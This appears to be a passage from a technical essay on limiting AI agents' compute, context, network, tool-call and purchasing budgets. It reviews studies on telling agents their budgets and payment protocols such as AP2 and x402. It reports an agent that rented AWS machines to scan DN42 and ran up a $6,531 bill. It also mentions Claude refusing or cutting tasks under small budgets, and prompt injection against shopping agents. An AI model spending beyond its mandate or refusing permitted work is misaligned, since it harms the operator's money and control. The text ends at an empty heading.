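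A kill is especially damaging when the agent's own loop runs in the same container as its tools, as it did here, because the record of the conversation can disappear with the failed command. The record is text, so a runtime can write it to disk after every turn, and Zhang's Agent libOS already saves checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues' statement that the record cannot be saved and restored therefore seems too strong. Even with a saved record, though, the running programs are lost, and restarting a large container takes time.

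Zheng and colleagues propose a nested control group for each command. The agent can say how much memory it expects to need, and the kernel slows or freezes less important work before killing anything. If a command is killed, the agent receives a plain-language message with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. They tested the kernel controller by replaying three recorded runs that together needed 1,233 MB, with 1,100 MB available. The kernel killed one run without the controller, but all three finished with it, and the most important one was only 2.8% slower. Because recordings can't respond to messages, the test didn't show whether agents make good use of the feedback.

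Memory limits can also change how capable a model appears to be. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic (2026) found a 6-percentage-point gap in scores between the most and least generous resource configurations on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the test system used each task's specified memory both as the guaranteed amount and as the level at which it killed the container. A momentary spike could therefore end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers set new limits after running the tasks with ample resources.

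Slowing a command is less disruptive than killing it, but it can mislead an agent whose task is to make a program faster. If a test needs ten processor cores and gets six, the agent may blame its latest change for the delay. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated ten tool calls ten times under each of three allocations, and the calls were slower and more variable under the smaller allocations. When sandboxes competed for resources, some of the agents' final scores rose and others fell.

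Their system delays the model's reply until the machine has enough free capacity, so the wait comes before the command starts and doesn't distort its measured time. It predicts a command's processor use from the highest peak among the last three demanding commands. If the prediction is at least half the sandbox's limit, it reserves the whole limit. This resembles reserving money before a model call, except that the prediction can be too low. When it is, the system has to shut down some sandboxes and rerun their commands later. It still achieved 3.8 to 10 times the throughput of giving every sandbox its full allocation the whole time.

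Li and colleagues also found that processor and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost of running agents with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. At that 74.2% share, a Luna run that reached a $1 cap on model calls alone would cost about $3.90 in total.

Disk space needs its own limit, because io.max restricts only the speed of reading and writing, so a slow download can still fill a disk. A file-system quota or a fixed-size virtual disk makes writes fail once the allotted space is full. Container images can take up a lot of space before an agent does anything. The 114 images that Zheng and colleagues used took up 456 GB.

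### The context window and stored notes

For an agent, "memory" can also mean the text available to the model. The instructions, the tool descriptions, the record of the run and the model's answer must all fit in the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens. If the instructions and tool descriptions take 10,000 and the runtime reserves 20,000 for the answer, 170,000 remain for the record, or 85 turns at 2,000 tokens each. A single test log of 50,000 tokens takes up the space of 25 turns.

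When the context window is full, the provider rejects the next request unless the runtime makes room. Dropping the oldest turns takes the least computation, but those turns often contain the user's original requirements. The runtime can instead shorten long tool results, which risks removing the one line that explained a failure. It can also have a model summarise the older turns. A summary preserves the general course of the work, but it requires another model call and may get details wrong. If it omits a failed repair, the agent may try the same repair again.

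A summary of earlier turns can easily omit a user's restriction, such as "don't touch the live database", and this is the most dangerous omission. The runtime should therefore store the task, the user's restrictions and any unfinished actions separately, and insert them again after each summary.

If the runtime condenses those 170,000 tokens to 10,000, the agent has room for another 80 turns. The runtime can repeat this until another budget runs out.

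Some runtimes also let an agent store notes in files or a database, where they remain after the context is summarized or the run ends. Text takes little disk space, so the more important limit is how many notes fit in the context window. Five hundred notes of 200 tokens each would fill half of a 200,000-token window. The runtime therefore has to select some, usually by searching for relevant ones, and a note that the search misses is of no use in that run.

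If the notes themselves have a cap, the runtime can reject new ones, merge similar ones or delete the oldest. Deleting by age is risky because the oldest note may be a rule that someone wrote down once and still applies. Keeping everything is also risky because an outdated server address looks just as reliable as a current one.

### Network volume and network destinations

Control groups have no comparable setting for network traffic, so a firewall or a proxy (a server that relays all of the sandbox's traffic) has to count it. A limit on the volume of traffic doesn't restrict where the agent can send data, so that requires separate rules about destinations.

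| Control | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on bytes | Huge downloads, large traffic bills, copying data in bulk | Leaking a password or key |
| Cap on requests | Endless calls to one service | A single harmful request |
| Cap on open connections | Overloading a server with parallel downloads | The same downloads one after another |
| Cap on distinct hosts | Broad scans of a network | Heavy or harmful traffic to one host |
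| List of allowed destinations | Contact with any other host | Misuse of an allowed host |

A practical traffic budget does not stop an agent from leaking secrets. A private key file is about 3 KB, so an upload budget of 10 MB would allow an agent to send more than 3,000 of them. A budget small enough to prevent a leak would also prevent nearly all useful work.

A rule limiting which sites the agent can contact is better suited to that problem. For some of its coding tests, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, denies network access by default. A proxy allows downloads from a list of package registries, the public collections from which programmers install software, and blocks everything else. Cursor calls this a best-effort control. One weakness is that an allowed site may also accept uploads. Traffic is also usually encrypted, so a simple proxy can see which host the agent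 contacts and count the bytes, but can't read or count individual requests.

In Zhang's runtime, an action must fit its budget and also be authorised separately. The agent may send data only to recipients in a register that it can't edit. Zhang acknowledges that the runtime can't stop an approved recipient from passing the data on.

### The agent that tried to scan DN42

In May 2026, an AI agent tried to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, and the agent's operator received a $6,531.30 bill from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers by the hour. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident from the point of view of DN42's participants.

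On 9 May, the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, explaining that its operator wanted an index of the network and that its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. They told it to read the registration guide. The agent later submitted a registration itself and set up machines on AWS. The operator shut it down after 24 hours. If the agent ran up the whole bill in that time, it was spending about $272 an hour, whereas a small rented server costs a few cents an hour.

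The hobbyists misled the agent and tried tarpits on it, which are traps that keep a program busy with useless material, so it might have spent less if they had left it alone. The task was also open-ended. One question was how long it would take to scan the address block fd00::/8, which contains 2¹²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, addresses. Checking a billion addresses a second would take around 4 × 10¹⁹ years, so the agent could not have rented enough machines to finish the scan.

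Strict limits on the agent's sandbox would not have prevented the bill. Ordering a large machine takes a few kilobytes of traffic and almost no processor time. The machine runs in Amazon's data centre, outside the sandbox's control group. A cap on distinct hosts would also have missed the scan, because the rented machines' traffic doesn't pass through the sandbox. A list of allowed destinations wouldn't have helped either, since the operator had given the agent an AWS key and would presumably have allowed AWS.

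The key's expiry date set only a loose time limit, since six more days at the same rate would have added about $39,200. An expired key also blocks only new orders, and machines that are already running continue to cost money. They also continue to cost money after someone kills the agent, so the operator needs a list of everything it has rented and has to shut down each item separately. The cap on such spending has to apply to the AWS account or to the agent's authority to buy.

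## What agents do when they are told their budget

Every limit described so far works whether or not the agent knows about it. Telling the agent is a separate decision, so a developer can enforce a limit without telling the agent, tell the agent about a limit without enforcing it, do both, or do neither.

| | Agent doesn't know the limit | Agent knows the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | The run ends when the agent finishes | The agent may aim for a number that nothing enforces |
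| Enforcement | The cutoff comes without warning | The agent can prepare for the cutoff |

The argument for telling an agent its budget is that the agent can then plan around it. Suppose an agent has 12 tool calls to compare eight files and save a report. Opening the files one at a time would leave only four calls. If the agent knows its limit, it can read all eight files with one command, skip a low-value check and save the report early. Otherwise, it may use its twelfth call on another check and never save the report.

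It is hard to tell whether agents behave this way, because developers often start enforcing a budget and telling agents about it at the same time. In Ye and Tan's code review experiment, for instance, only the agents with limits received updates on how much they had used.

### A running count of tool calls

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested agents that answer difficult research questions with two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening pages. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 such questions, raising the limit for each tool from 30 calls to 100 increased the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 10.5% to 12.6%. The agent made 14.2 searches per question on average, up from 13.8, because it usually stopped when it had a plausible answer or was stuck.

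The researchers then added a "Budget Tracker", which inserts a line after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The agent's instructions also contain advice for each stage of the budget:

| Budget remaining | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Send three to five varied queries at once and open up to three pages |
| 30–70% | Send two or three precise queries and open one or two pages |
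| 10–30% | Send one focused query and open at most one page |
| Under 10% | Make one cheap call, and only if it is essential |

With 100 calls per tool, the tracker improved accuracy for all three models on all three sets of search questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. With the tracker and only 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, about as many as with 100 calls and no tracker. The cost per question fell from 9.9 cents to 6.8 cents.

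That saving comes from comparing two different caps. At the same cap of 10, the agent without the tracker cost 5.2 cents per question and answered 10.3% correctly. The tracker therefore made the agent spend about 30% more and get better results. Telling an agent its budget can encourage it to spend more as well as to save.

The largest gain came in a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, with Gemini 3 Flash.

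| Calls allowed | Solved without the tracker | Solved with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | Not reported |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

Under the 50-call cap, agents averaged about 46 calls with or without the tracker, so many runs must have ended at or near the cap. The most likely reason for the 18.6-point gain is that agents with the tracker finished their repairs in time, while the others ran out of calls partway through. The published averages can't confirm this, but the smaller gain at 70 calls fits, because fewer runs would reach that cap.

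The tracker also helped in simulated customer service. With a budget of 10 calls per task, success rose from 47.8% to 55.5%, and the average number of calls fell from 6.3 to 5.4.

Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate system that also plans its searches and checks its own answers against the remaining budget. It answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, almost twice as many as the ordinary agent, but cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much. A fairer comparison is with running an ordinary agent several times and taking the most common answer. On a set of Chinese search questions, the new system reached 37% accuracy for about $0.23 per question, while repeated runs cost more than twice as much to reach the same accuracy.

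None of these tests can separate the effect of the count from the effect of the advice that came with it, or rule out that any extra line would have helped.

### A placebo for the budget announcement

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested that last possibility with a placebo, an irrelevant sentence about as long as the budget announcement. They ran coding agents 5,835 times on short programs with known bugs. At each turn, the agent submitted a complete corrected program, and the runtime returned the number of hidden tests that program had passed.

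The main test used 136 programs, with four runs per program in each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

| Condition | Extra sentence | Cap enforced | Solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | No | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Announcement only | Budget | No | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Silent cap | None | Yes | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap with placebo | Irrelevant | Yes | 60.7% | 992 |
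| Announced cap | Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The budget sentence gave the total and specified that both input and output counted toward it. The placebo described the task as one of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations.

Enforcing the cap without telling the agents lowered success by 20 points and cut the tokens per solved task about twelvefold. Most of the reduction probably came from stopping runs that were making no progress. In the baseline, 136 of the 544 runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. If each used nearly that much, together they account for over 90% of the baseline's roughly 5.5 million tokens.

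Agents solved 4.4 points more when told their cap than when the cap was silent, but a placebo, an irrelevant sentence, raised success by 7.2 points (95% interval 4.0 to 10.5). Compared with the placebo, announcing the cap changed success by −2.8 points (interval −6.2 to +0.7). The budget information may have done some harm, and any benefit was probably below one point.

Nobody knows why an irrelevant sentence helped so much. Nabi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that any added text changes what the model produces. The placebo's mention of an evaluation may also have helped, but they tested only one placebo wording, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. If that mention did help, the placebo wasn't neutral, and the −2.8 points could hide a small benefit from knowing the budget.

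Other forms of disclosure did no better. With a cap of about one attempt, announcing the budget lowered success by 4.2 points relative to the placebo (interval −8.1 to −0.2). A countdown at every turn led to 58.0% success, compared with 58.7% for a neutral line in the same place. Adding a request to plan produced 56.5%, and adding a warning that overspending would end the run produced 54.3%. These three variants had only 138 runs each, so small differences among them mean little. An earlier test on 18 other programs had suggested a 7.4-point benefit from disclosure under a one-attempt cap, which prompted the larger test that contradicted it.

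The result applies to a narrow setting. It comes almost entirely from one open model with 30 billion parameters, because the second, smaller model solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap. The agents had no tool calls to combine and no files to explore. Judging by the counts, every failed run under the 1,532-token cap ended because the budget ran out. The cap left room for only two attempts, so an agent that knew its budget could do little with that information except try to write a better or shorter first answer.

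Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that telling an agent its budget might be more useful when the limit is on turns rather than tokens. A model can count its turns but can't easily count its own tokens.

### One budget for six problems

Planning matters more when tasks share a budget. Suppose an agent has 12 actions and six problems, five of which need two actions each and one of which needs eight. It can solve five problems by doing the two-action ones first, but if it starts with the eight-action one, it has four actions left and solves only three in total.

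*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each set contained three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without labels. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such a set. In one version, the model wrote a single long answer without tools. In the other, it used tools, and the runtime showed it how many actions it had used and how many remained.

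For comparison, the researchers ran each problem separately at several budget levels, five times per level. They then calculated which division of the same total budget would have produced the most correct answers. Across six models and all settings, this division did better than the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. The table shows how many programming problems out of six models with tools solved on average.

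| Model | Own division, 20% budget | Ideal division, 20% budget | Own division, 80% budget | Ideal division, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

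The real gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The ideal division relies on results that no agent could know in advance. It also uses whichever budget level scored best on each problem, based on only five runs per level, so some of those levels will have scored best by luck.

Wang and colleagues also tried splitting the budget equally across problems, which requires no knowledge of how hard each one is. At the 80% budget without tools, the equal split beat the models' own choices for three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). This comparison, too, favours the equal split, because a problem counted as solved if even one recorded success used no more than a sixth of the budget.

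The models' behaviour is better evidence that they divide budgets badly. Without tools, every model did worse on the last problem than on the first at both budget levels, even though the problems were in random order. They seem to have spent the budget on problems as they came. With tools, four of the models changed their strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5–63.4% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. Seeing the balance was clearly not enough to make the models divide the budget well. Wang and colleagues didn't test tool-using agents without showing them the balance, so it may still have helped somewhat.

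Part of the gap in programming closed when an external rule required the agent to try every problem once before spending a second action on any of them. At the 20% budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. In abstract reasoning, the same rule lowered Hy-3's score from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because compilers and tests quickly show whether a program is promising, while a brief attempt at an abstract puzzle reveals little.

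### Training agents to keep to a budget

If telling a model its budget in the prompt isn't enough, a developer can train it to use that information. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models this way, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Most of the work used AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. They trained separate versions of each model to handle budgets of steps, tokens or app calls, and each agent could read its total and remaining budget at every turn.

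Before this training, the models used that information poorly. When allowed 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of its tasks within budget and the smaller one completed 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model stayed within its limit in fewer than half of its runs.

The training process runs the agent on many tasks, scores each run and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven ways of scoring a run, including these:

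- **Gate** gives 1 point for a task solved within budget and 0 for anything else.
- **Gate-Neg** also subtracts 1 point from every run that overspends, so failing within budget scores better than succeeding over it.
- **Sigmoid-Gate** gives 1 point for any solved task but subtracts a penalty that grows with the overspend.
- **Dual** combines a penalty for how often the model overspends at a given budget with one for how far the run went over.
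- **Trunc** stops each training run at the budget and scores only the work done by then.

For a run that costs C with a smaller budget B, the Sigmoid-Gate penalty is

2 / (1 + e^(−2(C/B − 1))) − 1.

A run that goes 50% over budget loses about 0.46 points, so it scores 0.54 if it solved the task and −0.46 if it didn't.

Models trained with the better scoring rules had higher success within budget and better compliance than untrained models or models trained on success alone. Dual came closest to the best rule at each budget, falling short by 2.9 percentage points on average. Gate, which is much simpler, fell short by 3.3. Gate-Neg generally led to the best compliance but fell short by 6.0 on success, perhaps because the model became too cautious near the limit.

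Trunc did even worse, at 7.6. A cutoff is necessary when the agent is in use, but in training it removes the examples of overspending that the model could learn from. Lamb and colleagues trained most versions only once, so the order of the top few rules could easily change.

The training also taught the agents to combine app calls in a single step. With a budget of 10 steps, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step, and with 32 steps they made 1.5 to 1.6. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget, although they received the same advice to combine calls. These averages cover only the runs that stayed within budget.

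The improvements carried over to budgets the models hadn't seen in training and, for step budgets, to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. But no scoring rule produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff".

### Why the results differ

The positive and negative findings come from very different tests, and only two of the four projects compared agents that knew their budget with agents that didn't.

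| Work | Budget | Models | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 to 100 tool calls | Gemini and Claude models | +1.0 to +2.6 points in search with 100 calls per tool; +18.6 in coding with 50, compared with no message |
| Nabi and colleagues | About two attempts | One open 30-billion-parameter model | −2.8 points, compared with an irrelevant sentence |
| Wang and colleagues | 20% or 80% of normal use | Six large models | Not measured |
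| Lamb and colleagues | Various limits on steps, tokens or calls | Two small Qwen3.5 models | Not measured |

The search gains are smaller than the 7.2 points that Nabi and colleagues got from an irrelevant sentence. That effect may be smaller for other models and tasks, but it is still risky to credit a gain of one or two points to knowledge of the budget.

The 18.6-point gain in coding is much harder to dismiss in this way. It occurred in a long task with a limit the agent could count and a cap slightly below what many runs needed, which is where disclosure should help most. Disclosure probably helps less when an agent has only two attempts, because there is little to plan, or when the cap is very generous, because there is little reason to plan.

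The models' abilities may also explain part of the difference. The larger models in the Liu tests benefited without extra training, while the small Qwen models often overspent until Lamb and colleagues trained them. This comparison is weak because the tasks and prompts also differed. Wang and colleagues found that general ability, measured by a combined score from over fifty benchmarks, did not predict how well a model divided its budget.

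A better test would repeat the 50-call coding experiment under four conditions: no message, an irrelevant message, the advice without the count, and the count without the advice. Until someone runs it, developers have good reason to tell agents their call limit in long tasks and to check how this affects their own agents, but the evidence doesn't justify relaxing enforcement of the limit.

### Task budgets in Anthropic's API

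A runtime can show any model its budget by adding a line after each tool result, as the Budget Tracker does. Some services can do this automatically. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a test feature in which the developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens and Anthropic's servers insert a countdown that the model can read as it works. As of November 2026, the feature works with most of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but not in Claude Code. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, documents a similar countdown.

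Both companies describe the number as advisory. Claude may exceed it, for example when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. The enforced limit is the maximum output length of each request, but one task can include many requests, so the runtime needs its own cap on the total.

The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each token once, even when the runtime resends it. In Anthropic's example, an agent makes three requests to check a program for security problems. It generates 15,000 tokens and receives 4,000 in tool results, so the countdown falls by 19,000. The three requests together send about 20,800 input tokens, so the model processes about 35,800 tokens in total, though caching makes some of them cheaper.

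The gap widens as a run gets longer. In the earlier example of a 50-turn run with 2.55 million input tokens, the countdown would fall by only about 100,000 tokens. A developer who wants to limit spending has to calculate the cost separately.

The countdown can also restart. A new user message starts a fresh budget unless it contains tool results, so even a message that says only "Continue" resets the count. If the runtime shortens the record itself, it has to pass on the remaining budget, or the count restarts from the full budget.

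Anthropic warned in the June 2026 version of *Task budgets* that Claude may refuse a task, drastically reduce its scope or stop early if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. None of the experiments above measured this effect directly. Anthropic advised developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing other settings.

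## Limits on what an agent may buy

An agent's purchases need their own limit, separate from its budget for model calls. When an agent shops for a user, its operator pays for the model calls and the user pays for whatever the agent orders. A call that costs two cents can order a $900 laptop, and a budget for model calls would count only the two cents.

Purchases also take longer to settle than model calls. A shop may charge the card days after the order, charge less than it first asked for, or refund a returned item. Any limit on purchases needs rules for these cases.

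### A delegated payment, step by step

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. It relies on "mandates", which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of a pair of sneakers while the user is away. With a card, it goes roughly like this:

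1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts the limits: one pair of a particular shoe, from one shop, for at most $200.
2. A screen that runs ordinary code, without a language model, shows these limits to the user. Once the user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, it signs two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers whom it may pay and how much.
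3. The agent finds the shoes, and the shop signs an offer to sell them for $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this exact offer. It sends the payment part to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet.
5. The credential provider compares the payment with the limits. If it passes, the provider issues a payment token for this purchase.
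6. The shop checks the items against the Checkout Mandate and sends the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this offer.
7. The card issuer puts a hold on $199 of the user's money. The shop later makes the final charge, often when it ships the shoes.
8. If the user returns the shoes, the shop sends a refund.

AP2 doesn't move any money itself, as the payments company Eco explains, so the last two steps follow the rules of the card system.

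The sample mandate expires after an hour. It contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a product page, so they treat the agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary code to do the checks.

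### Which party checks which limit

The limits themselves are in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and its counterpart for checkouts, while AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the checks.

| Limit | Form in AP2 | Who has to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | Highest and lowest amount | Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part |
| Cumulative | Budget for all purchases under one mandate | The same |
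| Frequency | For example once a day, with an optional maximum number | The same |
| Payee | List of allowed merchants | The same, while the merchant checks a similar list in the Checkout Mandate |
| Purpose | List of acceptable items and quantities | Merchant |
| Expiry | Date and time | Each party that verifies the mandate |

All of these are optional. The sneaker mandate limits the amount, the payee, the item and the time, but has no cumulative budget.

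The purpose of a purchase is the hardest of these to enforce. Code can check that a basket contains one pair of a listed shoe, but not that the shoes are suitable for a wedding. The merchant also profits from the sale, so it has little reason to be strict. Its signed offer and the mandates can at least be used as evidence in a dispute.

AP2 has no standard limit on daily spending. A frequency of "once a day" with a $50 maximum allows up to $50 a day, but only in a single purchase. To allow several purchases totalling at most $200 a day, a user could sign a new $200 budget every morning or define a new type of limit, which the protocol permits.

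A developer could easily get the units wrong. AP2 defines the maximum per purchase in cents, so 20000 means $200, but one example on the same page gives the maximum as 100.50. The cumulative budget has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one program writes a limit in cents and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes a hundred times too high.

The protection against using one mandate twice also has a gap. The agent's own software must not sign a second, overlapping purchase unless the first has been rejected. Credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping purchases, but need not. If the agent's software is faulty and nobody else checks, a mandate for one $200 purchase could pay for five. A cumulative budget of $200 should prevent this, because checking the budget is mandatory.

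### Forty purchases of $50

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $50 per purchase but sets no limit on the total. The agent misreads its task and places 40 orders of $50 each. Every order is within the per-purchase limit, but the user owes $2,000.

The user now adds a limit of $200 per day. When the wallet approves an order, it immediately counts the hold toward that day's limit.

| Time | Event | Counted for that day | Left that day |
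|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The agent places four orders of $50 | $200 | $0 |
| Monday, 12:00 | The agent tries a fifth order, and the wallet refuses it | $200 | $0 |
| Monday, 15:00 | One shop has only part of the order and charges $30 | $180 | $20 |
| Monday, 17:00 | A second shop cancels, and its hold ends | $130 | $70 |
| Monday, 18:00 | The agent places another order of $50 | $180 | $20 |
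| Tuesday, 00:01 | The agent places an order of $50 | $50 | $150 |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Three shops charge $150 for Monday's orders | $50 | $150 |
| Friday, 11:00 | A shop refunds $50 for one of Monday's orders | $0 | $200 |

**Holds.** If the wallet counted only final charges, Monday's first four orders would have added nothing to the total that morning, and the agent could have placed all 40 orders before any shop charged the card. This is the same mistake as letting sub-agents spend before the runtime has recorded their reservations.

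A wallet that places a hold, reserving money for a purchase, needs to tie the hold to its order and control who can cancel the hold. An open-source program listed on Ecosyste.ms places a hold on the budget when it checks a purchase, then confirms the payment or releases the hold. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8312*, a proposal for limiting agents' actions on a blockchain, one participant warned that if anyone can cancel a hold, an outsider can free up reserved budget and let spending exceed the cap. The final charge can also exceed the hold, as when a tip is added to a restaurant bill, so the limit may need a margin.

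**Refunds.** In the table, Friday's refund doesn't give the agent $250 to spend on Friday, because it belongs to Monday's count, and Monday is over. Under a cumulative budget of $600, however, a $50 refund could reasonably make another $50 available. The agent could then buy and return things indefinitely, but the net loss stays within $600 as long as the wallet restores only refunds it has received.

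AP2 tracks a cumulative budget by adding each approved amount to a total. It has no rule for subtracting refunds, so a user who returns the $199 shoes would still have $199 less to spend under that mandate, which is inconvenient but doesn't risk overspending.

If a $200 daily limit resets at midnight, the agent could spend $200 at 23:58 and another $200 at 00:01. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this, because the wallet would count Monday night's orders until Tuesday night. If the daily limit resets at midnight Coordinated Universal Time, a New Yorker's limit resets at 7 or 8 in the evening, depending on daylight saving time.

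With the daily limit, 40 purchases take ten days instead of one morning. The limit still permits $6,000 over 30 days because it restricts only the rate of spending, so it makes sense to combine it with a cumulative limit and an expiry date.

### Where the running total is kept

A signed mandate can set a $1,000 limit, but it can't track how much the agent has spent. Schrock (2026) points out in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, a proposal for an internet standard, that a signed token can't by itself enforce a budget shared by several copies of a system. Someone has to keep a running total and check each purchase against it.

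Enforcing a total budget is simple if every purchase goes through one wallet. However, AP2 lets a user allow several payment methods in the same mandate, such as a card and a bank account. If two companies handle the payments and each tracks only its own total, an agent with a $1,000 budget could spend $2,000. AP2 requires the verifier to track the total but doesn't define a record for the companies to share.

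The card industry is working on a shared record of users' instructions to their agents. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a system of signed purchase instructions that it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents the system as a way to know whether an agent does exactly what its user asked. In September 2026, EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments worldwide, published a draft framework that would complement such systems. It proposes "Intent Services" that payment companies could use to register a user's instructions, look them up and update their status. EMVCo names cumulative budgets as one reason that companies may need this shared record. The framework is still a draft, so it doesn't yet enforce anything.

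Even when a standard includes a cumulative limit, the software may not enforce it. FARIGATE sells a program that verifies AP2 mandates. According to its documentation, the cloud version records budgets and frequency limits but does not yet enforce them. If a company relies on the cloud version alone, a user could sign a $1,000 budget that has no effect. The program's records do show which limits it enforced.

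**Stablecoin payments.** Another protocol, x402, is meant for web payments, often of a few cents per request. It typically uses stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with the price and the accepted payment methods. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request. The server then usually relies on a company called a facilitator. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain but doesn't hold any money.

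The x402 documentation describes an "exact" method, for a fixed price, and an "upto" method, for a price that depends on use. Polygon, a blockchain network, gives the example of a model call that produces up to 4,096 output tokens. The buyer signs an authorisation for at most $0.05, and the seller then charges the actual cost, up to that limit. This works like a reservation, except that the signature doesn't usually lock the money, so the wallet could be empty by the time the seller tries to collect.

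Both methods limit a single payment. The common form of signed payment that Fireblocks documents has fields for the payer, the payee, the amount, the period of validity and a one-time number that prevents reuse, but none for a running total. If the accounting agent had made its 15,000 calls at up to $0.05 each, every payment could have been valid, and the total could have reached $750. *Cedulon* (2026), another proposal for an internet standard, warns that a looping agent can drain a payment system that has accepted a valid signature.

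The wallet's software therefore has to enforce the cumulative limit. The crudest way is to put only $20 in the wallet, which works as long as nothing refills it. Refunds are also harder than with cards, because no card issuer can reverse a completed stablecoin transfer. The seller has to send the money back in a new payment.

Dakota, which provides payment software, offers a more complete set of limits in an early test version. A user can set a maximum per payment and caps per period, such as a month. Previously, the only way to change a cap was to cancel the mandate and create a new one, which reset the running total to zero. The software can now amend a mandate without resetting the total. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the user raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left, rather than the $20,000 it would have had under the old method.

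| Design | Limit per purchase | Cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | Optional | Optional, and mandatory to check if present, but no shared record |
| EMVCo's draft framework | Relies on the user's registered instructions | Proposes the shared record that such a limit may need |
| x402, version 2 | An exact or maximum amount in every payment | None in the payment itself, so the wallet has to add one |
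| Dakota's software (early test version) | Yes | Yes, per period |

### Purchases that stay within the limit

A $50 limit won't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing for $49, and neither will a list of approved merchants if the shop is on it. The user then has to rely on the shop's return policy or the company that handled the payment.

American Express plans to cover eligible customers for charges caused by an agent's error, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026). The agent must be registered and must have sent in the customer's approved instructions, which can include the merchant and a maximum budget. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible, and the cover may not apply to subjective requests such as "best" or "really nice". American Express published its system for recording instructions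 in October 2026, but nobody was using it yet.

That exclusion is understandable, because an insurer can verify that an agent spent $60 under a $50 limit but can't easily decide whether a jacket was nice. But people are likely to give agents vague requests like this. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports payments lawyer Judie Rinearson's view that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A user who pays in stablecoins may not have that protection.

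### Agents that ran shops and chose sellers

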